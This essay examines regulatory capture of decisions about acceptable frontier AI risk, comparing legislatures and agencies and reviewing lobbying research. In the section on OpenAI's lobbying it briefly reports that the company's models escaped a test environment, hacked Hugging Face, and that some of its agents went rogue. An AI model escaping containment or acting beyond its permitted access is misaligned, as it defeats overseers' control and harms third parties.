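# Legislatures, Agencies and Industry Capture over AI Risk

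## What would it mean to capture a decision about acceptable AI risk?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, by its own efforts, turns public policy away from the public interest and toward its own. Scholars developed the idea by studying railways, airlines and trucking, and people now apply it to artificial intelligence. One AI policy open to capture is the decision about how much risk the public should accept from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which are trained by a small number of companies called frontier developers. These models may help users mount cyberattacks or make weapons, and no developer can eliminate that risk while still offering the models. Somebody therefore has to choose how much risk to accept, and that level is called the risk tolerance.

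Legislatures and government agencies are both venues, meaning places where someone can make a binding decision about acceptable AI risk. Companies with a great deal at stake will try to influence whichever venue makes the decision, so anyone designing AI law has reason to ask which is easier to influence. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that both are prone to capture by the best-organized interests, which in technology means the largest firms. He bases this prediction on economic theories of politics and uses it to argue for very few new technology laws. Testing the prediction requires a clear definition of capture.

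### Where the idea came from

The political scientist Marver Bernstein wrote one of the first long treatments of capture, *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He thought American agencies such as the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, went through a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. In his account, a public campaign against an industry's abuses leads to the creation of an agency. The campaigners then lose interest, but the agency still deals with the firms every day, and over the years it grows rigid and comes to serve them.

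The life-cycle theory has not held up well. Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, followed eight agencies over their whole lifetimes and reported a result contrary to the theory's prediction. Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, compared several agencies' budgets with the theory's predictions and tentatively concluded that groups other than producers had an influence the theory could not explain. He also argued that a captured agency can recover once a mass public starts to reward politicians for caring about what the agency regulates.

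The Chicago economist George Stigler went further than Bernstein in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries seek out regulation, and that "as a rule" an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. An industry would want rules rather than cash, he argued, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, while a rule can keep them out. His main example was the limits American states set on truck weights in the early 1930s. He found looser limits in states where railways carried freight over longer distances. Trucks competed with railways mostly on short routes, so he attributed the pattern to the railways' influence.

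Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture". They also fault him for barely distinguishing legislators from bureaucrats, although the two face different incentives. Bernstein wrote about agencies, while the truck limits and occupational licences that Stigler studied came mostly from state legislatures. Early work therefore cast suspicion on both agencies and legislatures, but nobody had compared them.

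### What a claim of capture has to show

Most careful work now starts from the definition of capture in Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Regulation is captured when its text or application moves "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's interest, and the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Capture can produce lax rules as well as strict ones that shut out competitors.

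The definition separates capture from lobbying, bribery and honest decisions that happen to suit industry, all of which people confuse with it. Lobbying is an attempt to influence officials, such as by meeting a senator's staff or writing to an agency. It may fail, or it may succeed because the company was right, in which case the public gains too. Bribery is the crime of exchanging money or favours for an official act. A firm could capture a policy by bribery, but officials can also serve an industry without taking anything from it. They may hope for a job there, fear a political or legal attack, or have spent so long with people in the industry that they see its problems the same way. An honest decision can also suit industry. If new tests showed that a feared ability of AI models was harmless, a regulator who relaxed the rule would please developers while doing her job.

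Carpenter and Moss turn the definition into a test. Someone who claims capture should:

1. state what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be mistaken;
2. show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry acted with that aim, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Even defining the public interest is difficult. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to derive it from welfare economics or from the repeated choices of democratic majorities. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that it could be inferred from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. An observer can then compare an agency's rules with its statute, but can't test a legislature this way, because the statute itself may be the result of capture. Carpenter and Moss come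 close to accepting this when they write that deregulation by elected lawmakers is less likely to fit their definition of capture than deregulation by a regulator. A count of proven captures would therefore be skewed toward agencies, partly because the standard comes from legislation.

Most claims of capture fail to establish cause. Carpenter and Moss find that accusers often point to the industry's motive instead of showing what it did. Accusers like to cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come to see things the railways' way. The letter shows that one interested person expected capture, but not that the commission was in fact serving the railways.

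The truck limits have the same weakness. Carrigan and Coglianese relay an innocent explanation. Thinly populated states have longer rail hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on their roads, so a legislature that gave no thought to the railways might have chosen the same limits. Stigler had better evidence from Texas and Louisiana, which limited trucks to a 7,000-pound load if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Road safety hardly explains that difference.

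Cary Coglianese argues in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, that observers can see lobbying but not its influence, which is the difference between what regulators did and what they would have done without it. Laziness, short-sightedness and incompetence also produce policies that favour an industry. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the Harvard book, Carpenter adds that a match between policy and an industry's wishes may reflect ordinary representation or an interest the industry shares with the public. Carpenter and Moss think the best-supported American case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which according to Stigler had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. Even in that case, they call proof of the industry's role elusive.

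A standard this strict will miss real cases, as Carpenter and Moss admit, but they accept this because they think false accusations are much more common. For AI, the evidence so far is mostly testimony. For their 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, whose main worry was that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too much over others. The interviews are good evidence of what informed people fear, but they cannot establish what policy would have been without the companies.

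### Risk tolerance in numbers

Safety engineers usually describe a risk by how bad an event would be and how likely it is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. Suppose the event is an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people. If the law allows a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths are 1,000 × 0.0001, or 0.1 a year. If it allows 1 in 100, they are 10 a year. The two policies could be identical except for that number, and the second would allow a hundred times as many expected deaths.

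| Tolerated yearly chance | Expected deaths per year | Chance of at least one such event in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | about 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | about 5% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | about 40% |

The same figures illustrate Carpenter and Moss's distinction between weak and strong capture. Suppose developers would run a risk of 1 in 100 without a rule, a limit of 1 in 10,000 would serve the public best, and lobbying produces a limit of 1 in 1,000. The public then bears ten times the expected deaths it would under the best limit, but a tenth of what it would bear with no rule. Leaving aside compliance costs, this is weak capture, because the rule is worse than it should be but still better than none. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it entirely.

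Some industries use explicit numerical limits on risk. American aviation authorities hold that failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. The units matter as much as the figures, because a limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant allows a country with fifty plants fifty times the risk of a country with one. Under a limit on each AI model, the total risk allowed would likewise grow with the number of models.

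Frontier AI has no settled equivalent. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company promises extra safeguards. It is a proxy for risk that doesn't specify how likely or how severe the harm would be. A law could also avoid numbers by forbidding "unreasonable risk", which a regulator or court would then have to interpret. Both approaches imply some tolerance for risk without stating what it is.

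### Moving the tolerance while the number stays put

Imagine a law that tolerates a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 for the attack that kills 1,000 people, and a model whose true risk is 1 in 100. A company that wants to release the model need not touch the number. (The figures that follow are invented.)

Capture could change the definition of harm. If the law counts only deaths that the model causes without a human criminal in between, and those deaths make up one hundredth of the danger, the model's counted risk falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 and the model passes. A definition that starts at 1,001 deaths would exclude the attack altogether.

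Coverage works differently, because it determines who must meet the limit. Suppose ten models each carry a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. If the law covers all ten and reduces each risk to 1 in 10,000, their combined risk is about 1 in 1,000. If a size threshold, based on the developer's revenue or the computing power used in training, excludes nine of them, the combined risk is about nine times as high. Lawmakers can have a good reason for such thresholds, which spare small firms costs they cannot afford, so the presence of one in a statute does not prove capture.

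The choice of tester also matters. A legal limit can only apply to estimated risk, and the estimate depends on how hard the tester looked. A company that picks the questions, the tools and the hours spent can miss a dangerous ability without lying. But its engineers know the model best, which is a legitimate reason to let them do the testing.

The burden of proof can decide a case on its own. Suppose testers could repeat the same realistic trial of a model many times, though they cannot do this for a catastrophe. A model that fails once in 100 trials has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row, so 300 clean trials are fair evidence against a failure rate that high. They are almost no evidence that the rate is as low as 1 in 10,000, which would take around 30,000 clean trials to support. If the legal limit is 1 in 10,000 and the developer must prove that its model is within it, 300 clean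 trials are not enough for the model to be released. If the regulator must instead prove that the model exceeds the limit, the same trials do not show that, and the model is released.

Capture is most complete when each developer sets its own threshold. Ziosi and colleagues list "risk bearing capacity" as an established technique. It is the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. A company may reasonably use this measure for its own affairs, but it can lose no more than it owns, and the measure leaves out the people outside the company who would die in an attack.

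A developer with that freedom can also choose what to compare its model with. Many companies now assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's latest model or the company's own previous one. If every release may be 10% riskier than the last, ten releases multiply the risk by about 2.6, though each increase looks modest. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" pattern. European transport regulators also compare new systems with old ones, but they require the new system to add no risk.

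People usually settle which questions about acceptable risk policymakers will take up, and on what terms, before anyone argues over a numerical risk threshold. That may be why the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named agenda-setting, or influence over those choices, more often than any other route of industry influence. It came up in 15 of 17 interviews, followed by advocacy in 13.

### How a legislature and an agency each decide

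In the United States Congress, a member introduces a bill and the leadership sends it to a committee, which may hold hearings, rewrite it or let it die. Most bills die there. A bill that gets out of committee needs a majority in the House of Representatives and, in practice, 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president may veto it. Each of these stages is a veto point, where one person or body can stop the decision. Legislators don't have to explain their votes in writing, and a company can have a clause changed at any stage up to the last. The resulting law can set the risk tolerance itself or leave that choice to an agency, which is called delegation.

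An agency can act only within the powers that a statute gives it. To make a binding rule, it normally goes through notice and comment under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes the proposed rule with its reasoning, and anyone may send written comments, usually for a month or two. Companies, trade associations and campaigners all do. The agency then publishes a final rule, in which it answers the significant comments and explains what it changed. The White House reviews major rules before publication. Anyone the rule harms can sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency ignored important evidence or went beyond its statute. The procedure leaves a public file of who asked for what and how the agency replied. Researchers trying to find out what caused a clause in a bill seldom have such a record.

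Much of an agency's work happens outside that file. Its staff issue guidance, grant waivers, choose which tests to accept, and decide whether to punish violations, mostly without inviting public comment. Dickinson argues that agencies increasingly avoid rulemaking because it has become so slow and open to legal challenge, and rely instead on guidance and informal enforcement, where outsiders see less.

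## Would captured AI rules be too lax or too strict?

People who worry about capture disagree about which way companies would push the risk tolerance for frontier AI, whoever sets it. Some expect the leading developers to seek strict rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. This is entry-barrier capture, the kind Stigler suspected was behind limits on truck weights. Others expect developers to seek weak rules or none, which is corrosive capture. A company can therefore arouse suspicion by asking for regulation or by opposing it, depending on which kind of capture the observer fears.

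### Strict rules that keep rivals out

Much of the cost of obeying a safety rule is fixed, so a company pays about the same amount however many customers it has. Suppose, using invented figures, that a law requires tests, audits and security staff that cost $50 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25% of it on compliance, while one with $200 million would spend 25% and might give up. The large developer could gain more from losing that rival than it spends on compliance, so it might favour the law even if the tests did nothing for safety.

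Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, think AI is especially exposed to this. Training a leading model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little, so the market already tends to concentrate in a few firms. They warn that safety standards could add a new barrier to entry, and they note that the heads of Google and OpenAI asked for more regulation in 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models.

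Companies have sought this sort of protection for a long time. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, pointed to London's weavers, who in the thirteenth century got a clause into Magna Carta about how people across the realm should weave cloth. Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency. His title refers to the laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Kiesling, in *The Continuing Relevance of the Bootlegger-And-Baptist Model*, explains that both groups gained from these laws and so had reason to lobby for them. Baptists wanted less drinking, and bootleggers wanted a day without legal competitors. The Baptists supplied a moral reason that a politician could repeat in public, which the bootleggers could not. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the theory "perhaps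 novel but crude".

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the story of the Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation created a cartel of approved vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source rivals. His firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has an interest in the question.

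The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, has set out the argument in more detail. It says safety advocates alarm legislators who know little about the technology, which makes a strict law politically easy to support. Established developers then use their lobbyists and technical knowledge to shape the definitions so that the costs fall on other firms. The institute thinks fierce competition gives them a motive. Technical leadership has alternated between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. Such competition might make an incumbent want protection, but the institute does not identify an AI law that an incumbent shaped in this way.

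Some historical claims of entry-barrier capture have turned out to be wrong. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed the existing broadcasters, who benefited. Moss and Carpenter report in the *Conclusion* to their book that closer study found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, because it kept costs down.

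Thomas Metcalf's article *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), whose abstract Longterm Wiki reproduces, is one of the few academic treatments of capture in AI safety. Metcalf argues that the field has enormous potential for capture, examines the harms that captured safety rules would cause, and criticizes several proposed remedies. He defines capture as powerful organizations' use of regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. This definition fits a licence that shuts out competitors much better than a safety bill defeated by lobbyists, so a reader who uses it will mostly look for rules that are too strict. Dickinson cites Metcalf for the claim that rapid innovation, concentrated resources and companies' superior information make AI prone to capture, but these conditions would be just as useful to a company that wanted weak rules.

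*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing agency that would approve frontier models before release. To protect small firms, the agency would cover only the largest projects of the largest firms and use some of the fees they pay to subsidize newcomers. The paper also points out that approval systems can favour big, established producers without any capture, since frequent applicants tend to get faster decisions and have less to prove. If only large firms won approval, that alone would therefore not show that they had lobbied for that result.

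### Weak rules, or none

Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is now probably much more common than entry-barrier capture in the United States. They attribute the change to the kind of rules Congress and agencies now make. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly where, so an airline that influenced the board could win a protected market. Health, safety and environmental rules usually apply across many industries and bring companies little except costs, so companies try to weaken them. By this reasoning, what developers want from an AI law would depend on its form. They might try to use a licence requirement for training frontier models to keep out competitors, but try to weaken a duty to test for dangerous abilities.

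Events in Europe give some support to the experts who told Wei and colleagues that they feared weak rules. While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, according to Vipra and Korinek, Google, Microsoft and others pressed it to regulate the companies that build products on general-purpose models instead of the companies that make the models. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study how dividing duties this way could affect safety. In its model, a badly designed minimum requirement can make the whole system less safe than having no requirement, because the company that makes the base model spends less on safety when the law forces the company adapting it to spend more. This result is a mathematical possibility and does not establish that the same thing has happened in Europe.

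Companies can also escape a rule without changing its text. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that techniques such as encryption and synthetic data (artificially generated records) can put a company's data handling outside the scope of existing law, even though companies present them as ways to protect privacy or reduce bias.

The largest count of such conduct is in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin. The paper lists 27 patterns of corporate influence and finds 249 instances of them in 100 articles about the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The count indicates how often writers described such conduct. Carpenter and Moss's test requires establishing how far the conduct moved policy, which the count can't do.

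### What the firms have asked for

OpenAI's position has changed a great deal in a year. In an August 2025 letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork" of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. California's legislature was then considering SB 53, a bill requiring developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against the bill, which Newsom signed that September.

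By June 2026 OpenAI was proposing a federal framework based on the state laws. The company's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) also called for a stronger role for CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. In August, the company asked California to go beyond SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing and to strengthen their cybersecurity.

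In September OpenAI called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, asks for common tests, independent assessments, cybersecurity requirements and incident reporting. These would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and spare start-ups. He also endorses four more California bills and admits that the company had previously declined to back some of the bills it now supports. He attributes the change to the recent jump in capabilities. He wants governments to agree on safety standards that would determine when development should slow or stop, but doesn't propose a level of acceptable risk.

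The simplest explanation for the change is that OpenAI learned from experience. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that the company called for the rules after some of its agents had gone rogue. But OpenAI has also said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that has already paid for safeguards gains if its rivals must pay for them too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the August proposals could create a "moat" around OpenAI if they eventually applied to smaller developers. He added that the protections might be needed anyway.

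A similar dispute arose over American textile regulation. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a federal cotton dust standard once they complied with it, and presumed that they liked the barrier it posed to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or broad public support for the rule could explain the firms' silence equally well. In OpenAI's case, the exemption for start-ups counts against the idea that the company wanted to keep newcomers out, although it would not help a well-funded newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

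Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, though it said it would prefer federal rules. This put the two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, on opposite sides of the bill. Andreessen Horowitz has argued for lighter rules than either company now supports. It wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI and leave model development mostly alone, partly to protect the start-ups it calls "Little Tech". Some of these firms and their executives have also spent money on elections.

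A rule can therefore help one AI company and hurt another, so anyone who claims that AI firms captured a law has to say which firms. For example, a developer that runs its model on its own servers can meet a duty to monitor what users do with software it probably already has. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot meet that duty because anyone can run a copy out of its sight. Lehane says that frontier rules should not become a way of regulating open models, and companies that release such models will judge any bill partly by whether it follows that principle.

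### Do warnings of capture serve industry too?

Some supporters of regulation think companies now use fear of capture to defeat rules they dislike. These supporters call the tactic reverse regulatory capture. A company claims that big firms are behind a rule, and people who distrust big firms then help defeat a rule that would have restrained those firms.

Carpenter and Moss describe something similar in older debates, where they find that people who casually claim capture very often demand the end of the policy or agency instead of its reform. In the AI debate, the R Street Institute concludes from the danger of capture that private bodies such as insurers and voluntary standards groups should govern AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also gives capture as one reason against a central government regulator. OpenAI, itself a large firm,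 correctly told Newsom in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often can't, at a time when it wanted fewer state requirements for itself.

Yandle's model also fits the politics of deregulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) applies it to a deregulatory administration and finds that narrow interests still need a moral argument, though different arguments succeed under different governments. In AI, opponents of regulation can appeal to the need to protect start-ups or stay ahead of China, much as supporters appeal to the fear of catastrophe. Vipra and Korinek say that large technology firms have used the race with China this way.

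An argument can be correct even when the person making it stands to profit. Start-ups do pay more per customer to comply, regardless of what Andreessen Horowitz has invested in them. And if an accusation of reverse capture were enough to dismiss a critic, supporters of a bad law could use it against anybody. Accusations of capture and reverse capture are both about people's motives, which can't establish what a rule does.

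Someone who thinks capture would make an AI law somewhat worse than it should be still has reason to support the law. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture, the only kind that would justify scrapping a rule, is rare. Vipra and Korinek warn about entry barriers as strongly as most opponents of regulation, yet they recommend high safety standards for the leading developers, like those for public utilities, and action by competition authorities to keep the market open.

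I suspect much of the disagreement is about the size of the risk. If a catastrophe is very unlikely, almost any expensive safety rule looks like a favor to the firms that can afford it. But at a yearly chance of 1 in 100, the same rule may be well worth its cost, even after it drives some competitors out.

### What each kind of capture would look like in a law

Entry-barrier and corrosive capture would leave different traces in a bill or an agency rule.

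| What to examine | If firms sought entry barriers | If firms sought weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| Changes during drafting | Lobbyists get costly duties added | Lobbyists get duties removed, delayed or made voluntary |
| Who supports the result | Leading developers do; start-ups and their investors object | Leading developers resist until the text is softer |
| Who must comply | Newcomers pay as much as the leaders, or existing models are exempt | Few developers, or few of their models |
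| Risk tolerance | Low on paper, with costs that buy little safety | High, vague, or left to each developer |
| After the law takes effect | Leaders defend it and fewer rivals enter | Leaders seek waivers, weak enforcement or repeal |

An honest legislature could produce several of these signs, so they are reasons to look for evidence of what the firms did. Support from a leading developer is especially hard to interpret, because a company may back a mild law to prevent a stricter one. Suppose a state sets a limit of 1 in 10,000, and developers then persuade Congress to override, or "preempt", it with a national limit of 1 in 1,000. The developers have publicly supported a new safety law that protects the public less than the state's law did.

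The same law can also involve both kinds of capture. If the $50 million a year in the earlier example paid for reports that no official read, the small developer would leave the market and the large one would release models as dangerous as before. Counting the remaining firms would reveal the barrier, but showing that the rule was lax would require estimating the risk from their models.

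## How do firms gain influence over legislators?

An AI developer needs legislators to write the clauses it wants or block the ones it opposes, whether it favors a strict AI law or none at all. It can donate to legislators' campaigns, do some of their staff's work, or hire lobbyists the legislators already know. Researchers have measured each of these channels, mostly in the United States and on issues unrelated to AI. The evidence is weakest for the popular idea that companies simply buy votes.

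### Campaign money and meetings

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, found little link between campaign contributions and how members of Congress vote after controlling for lasting differences between legislators and between their voters. They also asked why companies and other organized groups give at all, and concluded that most giving is a way of taking part in politics rather than an investment.

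Some studies find that money buys votes, but at implausibly low prices. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) cites an estimate that farm groups bought votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180.

Comparing campaign contributions with votes can overstate or understate the influence of money. Donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so contributions and votes can correlate even when the money has no influence. Donors may also concentrate on politicians whose support is in doubt, which can make effective contributions look useless. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) avoided this problem with a randomized experiment.

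In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted members of the House of Representatives to back a bill banning a chemical. It emailed 191 offices, all of the same party, asking each for a meeting with about a dozen of its supporters from the district, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The group described these supporters as donors in its emails to 64 randomly chosen offices and as constituents in its emails to the other 127.

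| Whom the office made available | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" made little difference to whether an office agreed to a meeting, but it changed who attended. Gaps as large as those in the middle two rows would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But 12.5% of 64 is only eight offices, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Some offices may also have taken "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill.

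A meeting with a senior official does not necessarily change a law. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and Kalla and Broockman say this reveals little about how contributions affect legislation. They also note that legislators may court people who could donate to them later or fund an opponent. Counting only the money donors spend would miss this influence, just as counting only the shots fired in robberies would miss the effect of guns. An AI company with a large election fund might likewise influence legislators without spending any money on their races.

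### Help for legislators who already agree

Lobbyists concentrate on their allies in the legislature. This puzzled political scientists for decades, because lobbyists who worked mainly by persuasion would spend most of their time on undecided legislators. Hall and Deardorff explained it by treating lobbying as a legislative subsidy, meaning help with facts, drafting and strategy that lobbyists give to legislators who already agree with them.

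In one model of lobbying, a legislator cares about many issues but has too little time and staff for all of them. A lobbyist is a specialist who has time to analyse a policy, draft an amendment, write a speech or count likely votes. This help doesn't change the legislator's opinions, but it lets her do more about the issue they share.

A hypothetical example shows why lobbyists help committed allies. Suppose an office has 100 hours a week and spends 10 of them on AI, and a lobbyist does 10 hours of its AI work for free. Hall and Deardorff assume that an office with more resources keeps dividing them in the same proportions. The office now has 110 hours, so it wants to spend 11 on AI. Since the lobbyist has supplied 10 of those, the staff do one hour themselves and spend the nine they saved on other issues. The lobbyist's ten hours have added only one hour of work on AI. The gain is proportional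 to the share of time an office already spends on AI, so the same ten hours would add five in an office that spends half its time on it.

Lobbyists can reduce this leakage by making their help depend on the legislator's effort. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, in which the giver adds money in proportion to what the recipient spends. A lobbyist with an idea for an amendment usually needs the legislator's staff to help work out the details and win over colleagues. If she matches their hours, each staff hour on AI achieves twice as much, and the legislator may drop something less important to make room.

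Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to avoid opponents, who would not use the help for the lobbyist's cause, and mostly to avoid the undecided, who might not. They expect lobbyists to favour committee leaders, who can advance or kill a bill with little effort. They also predict that groups with no money for campaigns will still get meetings if their research is useful. Groups that want strict AI rules can therefore lobby this way too.

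During the 2009 House debate on health care, lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech wrote all or part of the statements of more than a dozen lawmakers, according to a news report cited in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014). The lawmakers may have agreed with every word, but the company gave them a finished argument that their busy offices might never have produced.

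Hall and Miler also apply the subsidy model to legislators who challenge agency decisions. Intervening takes time, and legislators usually have little incentive to do it, so lobbyists do much of the work for legislators who share their view. A developer that loses an argument with an agency could therefore reopen it through a sympathetic member of Congress.

It is hard to say when a subsidy becomes capture, because Carpenter and Moss's test requires proof of causation. A company can help turn a legislator's vague preference into an amendment ready for a vote without changing her mind. An observer could seldom tell whether she would have produced the amendment without that help.

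### Lobbyists with the right connections

Many lobbyists used to work in government, a form of the revolving door. Clients might hire them for their ability and knowledge of how laws are made, or for their friendships with people in power. To separate these explanations, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had been congressional aides and whose former boss left office. A senator's departure changes the value of knowing that senator but not the former aide's ability.

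The study used lobbying reports for 1998 to 2008, which firms had to file every six months. Its main group was 88 lobbyists whose former bosses left the Senate and 145 whose former bosses left the House. It compared them with former aides from the same party and chamber whose politicians stayed. When a senator left, the revenue from a former aide's clients immediately fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist in the group, and stayed lower. The average effect of losing a House member was smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

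Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also found that the drop depended on the departing politician's power. Lobbyists suffered a substantial loss if their politician had sat on the Senate Finance or Appropriations committees or on Ways and Means, the House's tax-writing committee, but there was no clear effect for those whose politician had sat on none of these. Clients were apparently paying for a connection to someone who could shape the bill they cared about.

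Bertrand and her colleagues compared the roles of connections and expertise in lobbying, using records of about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They treated a lobbyist's donations to a politician as a sign of a connection, and work on a narrow range of issues as a sign of expertise. When a politician moved from a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to move into defence too, which a lobbyist offering only health expertise would have little reason to do.

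Bertrand and colleagues also found evidence that knowledge matters. Politicians were more likely to have cross-party ties with specialists than with other lobbyists, as one would expect if they wanted reliable information. Clients paid extra for both expertise and connections, but more consistently for connections. When Congress became more active on an issue, specialists' fees did not rise, because generalists started lobbying on it. Bertrand and colleagues add that large lobbying firms employed few people with technical training, even for work on biotechnology or nuclear energy.

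Both studies measure what clients pay, which is evidence of what clients believe, but a company could pay well for a former aide and still lose the vote. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019) review the later research in *Empirical Models of Lobbying* and still give weight to both exchanges of favours and the supply of information, so that research has not settled which matters more.

### Offices with too little staff

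The subsidy model implies that lobbyists' help should matter most to legislators with the fewest resources. American state legislatures are a good place to test this because their members' time and staff vary widely. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2014) studied the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which promotes pro-business laws across the states and writes model bills, draft laws that any legislator can introduce.

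Hertel-Fernandez used leaked ALEC documents to identify the states that enacted its bills in 1995 and the legislators who sponsored them, as he explained in an article for the LSE (2014). Legislators relied on ALEC more when they lacked the time and resources to develop laws themselves, especially if they were already sympathetic to business. Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts this pattern. The study was observational, though, and states with small legislatures may differ from the others in ways that also make them friendlier to business.

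Later work suggests that the practice was widespread. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin trained software to compare nearly 1,000 leaked model bills with every bill that state legislators introduced between 1995 and 2013. They estimate that 10,370 of the introduced bills, and 1,573 enacted laws, drew on the model bills. A match in wording or concept shows where a text probably came from, but the state might have written and passed a similar law without the model bill.

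Congress has more staff than most state legislatures, but its offices also depend on outsiders for information. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) asked senior aides how much their constituents supported particular policies. The survey covered 91 offices and five proposals, including the repeal of Obamacare, according to Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*. The aides' estimates were badly wrong, and the errors were larger among aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information.

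Part of this link may run the other way, since aides who misjudge public opinion might seek out groups that share their mistake. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in a follow-up, *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, that offices also contact stakeholders to ask for their opinions. A company that an office already knows may therefore gain a say without asking for one. These surveys did not cover AI, but an aide who hears mostly from developers could easily misjudge how much risk voters would accept.

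### Most lobbying campaigns fail

The best reason to doubt that these channels have much effect on policy is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), the largest study of its kind. It followed, for four years, a random sample of 98 issues on which somebody had lobbied the federal government. Sixty percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. According to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the study found that a side's money and lobbyists had little relation to whether it won, even when counting the resources of whole coalitions.

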